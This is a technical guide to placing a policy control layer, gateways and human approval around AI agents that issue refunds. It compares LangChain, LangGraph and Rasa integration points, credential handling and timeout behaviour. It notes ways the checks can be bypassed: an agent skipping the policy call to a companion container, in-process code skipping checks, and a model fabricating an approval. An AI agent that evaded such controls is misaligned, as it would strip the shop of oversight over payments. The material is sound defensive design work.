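The Agent Control Specification (ACS) collects its evidence through what Microsoft calls annotators, which can include web endpoints. Guardrails AI can run as a web service, so the shop could register its legal-advice validator as an endpoint and write this policy for replies:

```rego
default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
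    input.annotations.legal_advice.passed == true
}
```

If the service returns an unexpected response, `passed` is missing and the policy denies the reply. The validator should use the `noop` setting so that it only reports a result and leaves the decision to the policy.

The connection can also run the other way, with a custom validator that sends a tool call's arguments to the control layer and returns a `FailResult` if the verdict isn't `allow`. This suits an application that already passes its tool calls through a Guard. But a validator can only pass or fail, so `deny` and `escalate` look the same unless the program reads the error message. The `on_fail` setting should be `exception`, as in the earlier range check.

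A router's result can go into the snapshot that the program sends to the layer:

```json
{"route": "refund", "score": 0.82}
```

When a message matches no route, the program should send `"route": null` with the best score. This lets the policy distinguish an unmatched message from a crashed router, which sends nothing. A sensible rule would let unmatched messages reach the assistant but escalate any refund that follows, because denying those refunds outright would penalize customers for unusual wording.

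A matching route should never loosen a rule, because a customer's message can resemble a refund request without the customer being entitled to a refund. The program also needs to store the route that started the task, because a follow-up message containing only "58213" probably won't match any route.

### LangChain's tool-call middleware

According to LangChain's *wrap_tool_call*, the hook receives the call, the tool, the agent's state and the runtime, which can include the customer's login. This makes it the best place in LangChain to request a verdict:

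```python
@wrap_tool_call
async def ask_layer(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    account = request.runtime.context.account
    facts = await look_up_facts(call, account)
    verdict = await layer.check("pre_tool_call", call, facts)
    if verdict == "allow":
        return await handler(request)
    return ToolMessage(
        "The control layer did not permit this call.",
        tool_call_id=call["id"],
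        status="error",
    )
```

`layer` stands for the control layer's client, and `look_up_facts` fetches the order's owner and any earlier refunds. The tool runs only after the layer returns `allow`. If the layer crashes, the error also prevents the tool call.

LangChain's callbacks are mainly for observation. According to *LangChain agent guard*, documentation from the security vendor Arcjet, Arcjet's middleware can block a call but its callback handler cannot.

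Microsoft's toolkit has a LangChain adapter that uses `wrap_tool_call` and `wrap_model_call`. Microsoft's draft specification, *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), sets out several defaults that matter for refunds. Each session keeps the policy it started with, so lowering the limit to $100 doesn't affect conversations already under way. The standard checks deny further calls after 300 seconds, which could block a refund that waited all weekend for approval. The `require_human_approval` setting denies calls instead of pausing them, so the shop has to add the pause itself.

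### LangGraph's nodes and tool wrapper

In the refund graph, the shop could add a node called `ask_layer` after `check_order`. The node sends the relevant state to the control layer and stores the verdict, and a routing function reads it:

```python
def after_verdict(state):
    routes = {"allow": "pay", "escalate": "approval"}
    return routes.get(state["verdict"], "refuse")
```

After an employee approves, the graph should return to `ask_layer` before it pays. The layer can then confirm that the approval covers this refund.

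LangGraph also has a wrapper for tool calls, which receives the same four inputs as LangChain's middleware (LangChain, *ToolCallRequest*). Microsoft (2026) has published a LangGraph integration for its toolkit. Veto, a small vendor, offers a replacement for LangGraph's tool node that checks each call. When it denies a call, it sends the denial to the model as a message by default.

A tool wrapper would have no effect on the shop's current refund graph, because the `pay` node calls `payments.refund` directly without going through the tool node. The shop needs `ask_layer` for this graph and the wrapper for any agent loop it adds later.

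### Three places in Rasa

The custom action server is the best place to check a Rasa refund because it already receives the conversation record and can query the shop's database. Before `issue_refund` pays, its code can send the owner, the amount and the earlier refunds to the control layer, so every flow that uses this action gets the same check. If the verdict is `escalate`, the action stores it in a slot and the flow branches to `request_approval`.

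An autonomous step or a flow can also call an MCP tool without using the action server. Microsoft notes that MCP has no built-in point where a policy runs before a tool call, so the shop can put a gateway between Rasa and its MCP servers to check those calls.

The third place is the command generator, where the LLM writes commands such as `StartFlow(refund)`. Rasa lets developers replace its LLM components, so a custom generator could check each command with the control layer and remove `StartFlow(staff_discount)` if the customer isn't an employee. It couldn't confirm a later payment, because the flow may not yet have an order number or an amount when the generator runs.

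### Four placements compared

| Placement | Available context | Added delay | Credentials | Effect of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | Everything the program holds | Under 1 ms for fixed rules | Often shares a process with the payment credential | Depends on how the program handles the error |
| Companion process | What the program sends | About 40 ms in Shaw's laptop test of a separate service | Needs no payment credential | Program must choose to block or continue |
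| Gateway before the model | Prompts and model responses | Under 1 ms for text patterns, at least 30 to 200 ms for trained models | Can hold the model provider's key | Assistant gets no model responses |
| Gateway before the tools | Tool names, arguments and results | About 92 ms in Shaw's test | Can hold credentials for the tools | Assistant can talk but not act |

A check inside the application has the most context, but any malicious code in the same process can skip it. Posta (2026), in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, therefore calls the agent's process an untrusted domain. Posta writes for agentgateway, an open-source gateway, so the argument also favours its product, but it's still a good argument for payments.

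Moving the rules to a companion process protects them from changes by that malicious code, but the program can still act without checking them. Microsoft's *Integration Tiers* describes a container that runs beside the agent and answers policy requests over HTTP. The container doesn't intercept tool calls, so an agent can avoid the rules by bypassing the code that sends those requests. The container also can't redact replies without more code in the application.

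Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026) describes a gateway that sits in front of the model. It can mask card numbers with a text pattern and run several trained models in parallel, so these checks take only as long as the slowest one. The request is rejected if any check blocks it and fails if any check has an error. If four checks each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, about 4 requests in 1,000 fail, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single check.

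By default, this gateway blocks by returning an error code, which can crash an agent. Traefik therefore lets developers return an ordinary success code with a refusal message instead. The shop's program would have to detect that message, or it might show the customer "Please reformulate your request" as if the model had written it. The gateway also has no information about who owns order 58213 unless the application or another service supplies it.

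A gateway in front of the tools can stop the payment itself. Agentgateway 1.3 sends each MCP request to a policy server, which can pass it, reject it or change its arguments. The policy server can also pass, reject or change the tool's result. By default, agentgateway rejects the call if the policy server is unreachable. The gateway is effective only if the network blocks every other route to the payment tool.

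This gateway receives little of the conversation. The program can pass it facts in a request header, but a compromised program could pass another customer's account. A login token signed by the shop's identity system is safer because the agent can't forge it. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway of this kind, points out that a gateway can keep spending totals when the agent restarts. For refunds, the shop's payment records are a better source of totals because they also include refunds that employees made by phone.

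### Who should hold the payment credential

Any component that holds the payment credential can make a payment, even without a decision from the control layer. If the agent's process holds the credential, every check depends on the agent's code working correctly. The model should never receive the credential, and the control layer doesn't need it to compare $340 with $200.

The small payment service suggested earlier for LangChain should sit behind the tool gateway and hold the credential. It should check any approval as well as the owner and the amount. The gateway needs only a credential for calling this service, and the application needs only a credential for calling the gateway.

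The gateway could hold the payment credential, but it may also guard twenty other tools, and a break-in would expose them all. NHIMG, a site about machine identity, describes pairing approval for each exact operation with short-lived credentials, which limit how long a stolen credential is useful.

### The refund request in a combined system

Suppose the shop uses the LangGraph refund graph, with a router that checks each sentence of a message and a Guardrails AI validator that checks replies. A control layer that uses ACS's verdicts runs in a companion process, and agentgateway sits in front of the order and payment tools. This combination is a proposal, and the scores and ID numbers are invented.

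The customer writes about the broken blender and includes the order number. The account ID from the login is A17.

| Step | Data passed | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | The message and account A17 | `transform` | The program masks the card number |
| 2. Router | The masked message, by sentence | None | Refund scores 0.82 and legal 0.88 |
| 3. Before the model | The masked message, routes and scores | `allow` | The program sends the prepared sentence about lawyers, and the model extracts order 58213 |
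| 4. Before the order lookup | `find_order`, order 58213 | `allow` | The gateway forwards the lookup |
| 5. After the order lookup | The order record | `transform` | The gateway masks the card number, and the graph stores the owner and the price |
| 6. Before the refund | $340, A17 owns the order, no earlier refunds, no approval | `escalate` | The program creates refund R1 and approval request P9, tells the customer, and pauses |
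| 7. On Monday | R1 for $340, with P9 approved | `allow` | The graph calls the payment tool |
| 8. At the tool gateway | Order 58213, $340, R1 and P9 | `allow` | The payment service checks P9 and pays |
| 9. Output | The draft reply and the validator's result | `allow` | The customer learns that the refund has gone through |

Step 7 works only if the policy can recognise the approval. The shop would replace the rule that escalated every large refund with these:

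```rego
verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
    refund_to_owner
    total > 200
    not approved
}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    refund_to_owner
    total > 200
    approved
}

approved if {
    approval := input.snapshot.approval
    approval.status == "approved"
    approval.refund_id == input.snapshot.refund_id
    approval.order == input.policy_target.value.order
    approval.amount == input.policy_target.value.amount
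}
```

The program must fetch approval P9 from the approval system, because a model could generate an approval that no one gave. P9 should also record account A17, because the customer's login may expire over the weekend and the payment service will still need to identify whose refund the employee approved.

### When the control layer times out

The layer may not respond at step 6. ACS returns a denial when its own engine fails, but a companion process that has stopped responding returns nothing, so the program has to set a time limit, perhaps two seconds, and treat a timeout as a denial.

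No money has moved, so the program can safely retry later and meanwhile send a prepared message that the refund is delayed. If the timeout comes at step 7 instead, the program should keep P9 and retry with it so the employee doesn't have to approve the refund again.

The right response depends on the step in the conversation. At step 1, the program should stop before the unmasked card number reaches the router or the model. At step 9, the payment has already gone through, so the program can replace the unchecked draft with a prepared confirmation.

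A timeout after the payment is harder to handle. Agentgateway can check a tool's result as well as the request. If the policy server fails during the result check, the gateway rejects the call even though the $340 has already been paid. The program receives an error and may proceed as if no payment was made. It should look up R1 in the payment records, and any retry must reuse R1 so that the payment service doesn't pay twice.

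An integration may let a call or reply through when its safety check fails to complete. A sample by Sheth and Sambamoorthy in *Securing the Agentic Future* connects Galileo's Agent Control to Cisco's safety checks with a 15-second time limit and the setting `"on_error": "allow"`. If the shop copied it, a customer could wait 15 seconds and then receive an unchecked reply. Strands Agents raises an error by default, but developers can set it to deny the call or let it proceed instead.

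### When the approver changes the amount to $180

Suppose the employee decides on Monday that $180 is fair because the customer is keeping the blender's undamaged attachments. The approval system changes P9 to $180, and the graph copies that figure into its state. The graph then requests a new verdict because the earlier verdicts were for $340.

The verdict is `allow`, and the gateway and the payment service both receive $180. If a bug sends the old $340 with the new approval, the amounts don't match and the layer escalates the refund instead of paying too much.

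In an agent loop, if a $340 payment is edited to $180, the model may make a second call for the remaining $160, despite LangChain's default note about the edit. The policy catches this second call because the two payments total $340, which is above the limit. The final reply should take its amount from the payment result.

A further $20 would still pass because it brings the total to exactly $200. If the employee meant $180 to be final, the program should store $180 as the maximum for this order, and the policy should deny anything above that.

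This approver can edit the amount, so an agent in LangChain's per-call mode needs the control middleware listed after the approval middleware. The control layer then checks the edited call.

### How to resolve conflicting verdicts

If someone asks for $340 on another customer's order, the ownership rule returns `deny` and the limit returns `escalate`. The denial should take precedence, because an employee's approval of the amount doesn't change who owns the order. A reasonable order of precedence for the shop is `deny`, then `escalate`, then `transform`, then `allow`.

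When checks disagree, most existing products apply the strictest result. The Strands integration applies denials first, then instructions to retry, then permissions, and it denies any action that matches no rule. Microsoft's adapter and agentgateway both stop at the first denial. A later check therefore can't override an earlier denial, though it can still block an action that earlier checks allowed.

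Whoever writes an ACS policy has to resolve conflicts between its rules. If two Rego rules return different verdicts for the same refund, Rego raises an error, and ACS turns that error into a denial. The `not approved` condition in the earlier policy prevents this by letting only one of the two rules apply.

When denials always override permissions, an exception to an absolute ban has no effect. This matters for actions that Posta says a policy should normally block but allow in the right context, such as deleting records after the user has asked to clear out test data. Instead of banning deletion outright, the policy should include no general permission to delete and one narrow rule that allows it in that context.

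The order of checks matters when one of them changes a request. In agentgateway, later checks receive the altered version, but earlier checks have already run on the original, so masking should run first. No automatic `transform` should change the amount of a refund, because only a person can decide that $180 is enough.

### Asking for approval once

Several parts of the combined system could request an employee's approval for the same refund. LangChain's approval middleware might pause because the amount is above $200, and the control layer might then return `escalate` for the same reason. The shop should use one component to determine whether approval is necessary and one to request it. Here, those are the control layer and the graph, respectively. The gateway and the payment service only check the record.

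Default settings can also create duplicate review tasks. The automation company UiPath offers guardrails for LangChain that can send a violation to a reviewer. Checks on the agent or the model run both before and after it by default, so one conversation can produce two review tasks. UiPath advises running them at only one of those stages.

LangChain's retry middleware can repeat an approval request if it wraps the approval step. The approval middleware should come first in the list because any middleware placed ahead of it runs again when the agent resumes. Code that creates approval requests shouldn't go in that earlier middleware, since it would create a second request.

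An approval should cover one exact action. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's site, not an adopted standard, proposes that an approver sign the action with their key before it runs. An earlier version of the draft also bars requesters from approving their own requests and allows each approval to be used only once.

If P9 can be used only once and the payment service crashes after marking it as used but before paying, a retry would need another approval. The shop can avoid this by tying P9 to R1, so that the service accepts P9 as often as necessary for R1 but pays R1 only once.

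### When to do without a separate layer

A small shop with one assistant, one framework and one tool that moves money probably doesn't need a separate control layer. It can put the ownership check and the $200 limit inside `issue_refund`, and LangChain's approval middleware can pause large refunds with a one-line condition. A developer can read all of this code in a few minutes.

A separate layer wouldn't save this shop much work. The application would still have to look up the owner, add up earlier refunds, pause for approval and act on the decision. The layer would replace only the comparison, and the shop would have another service to run. If that service is available 99.9% of the time and fails closed, refunds stop for almost nine hours a year.

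If the agent can run arbitrary code or has many third-party packages, the payment credential should still have its own small service, even in a shop this size. That protects the money without a policy language or a gateway.

The case for a control layer gets stronger when the shop adds a second assistant on another framework, or when the people who set the refund limit aren't the people who release the code. Until then, the shop can prepare for a move by keeping the rule in a single function that takes the owner, the amount, the earlier refunds and the approval, which a control layer would also need.
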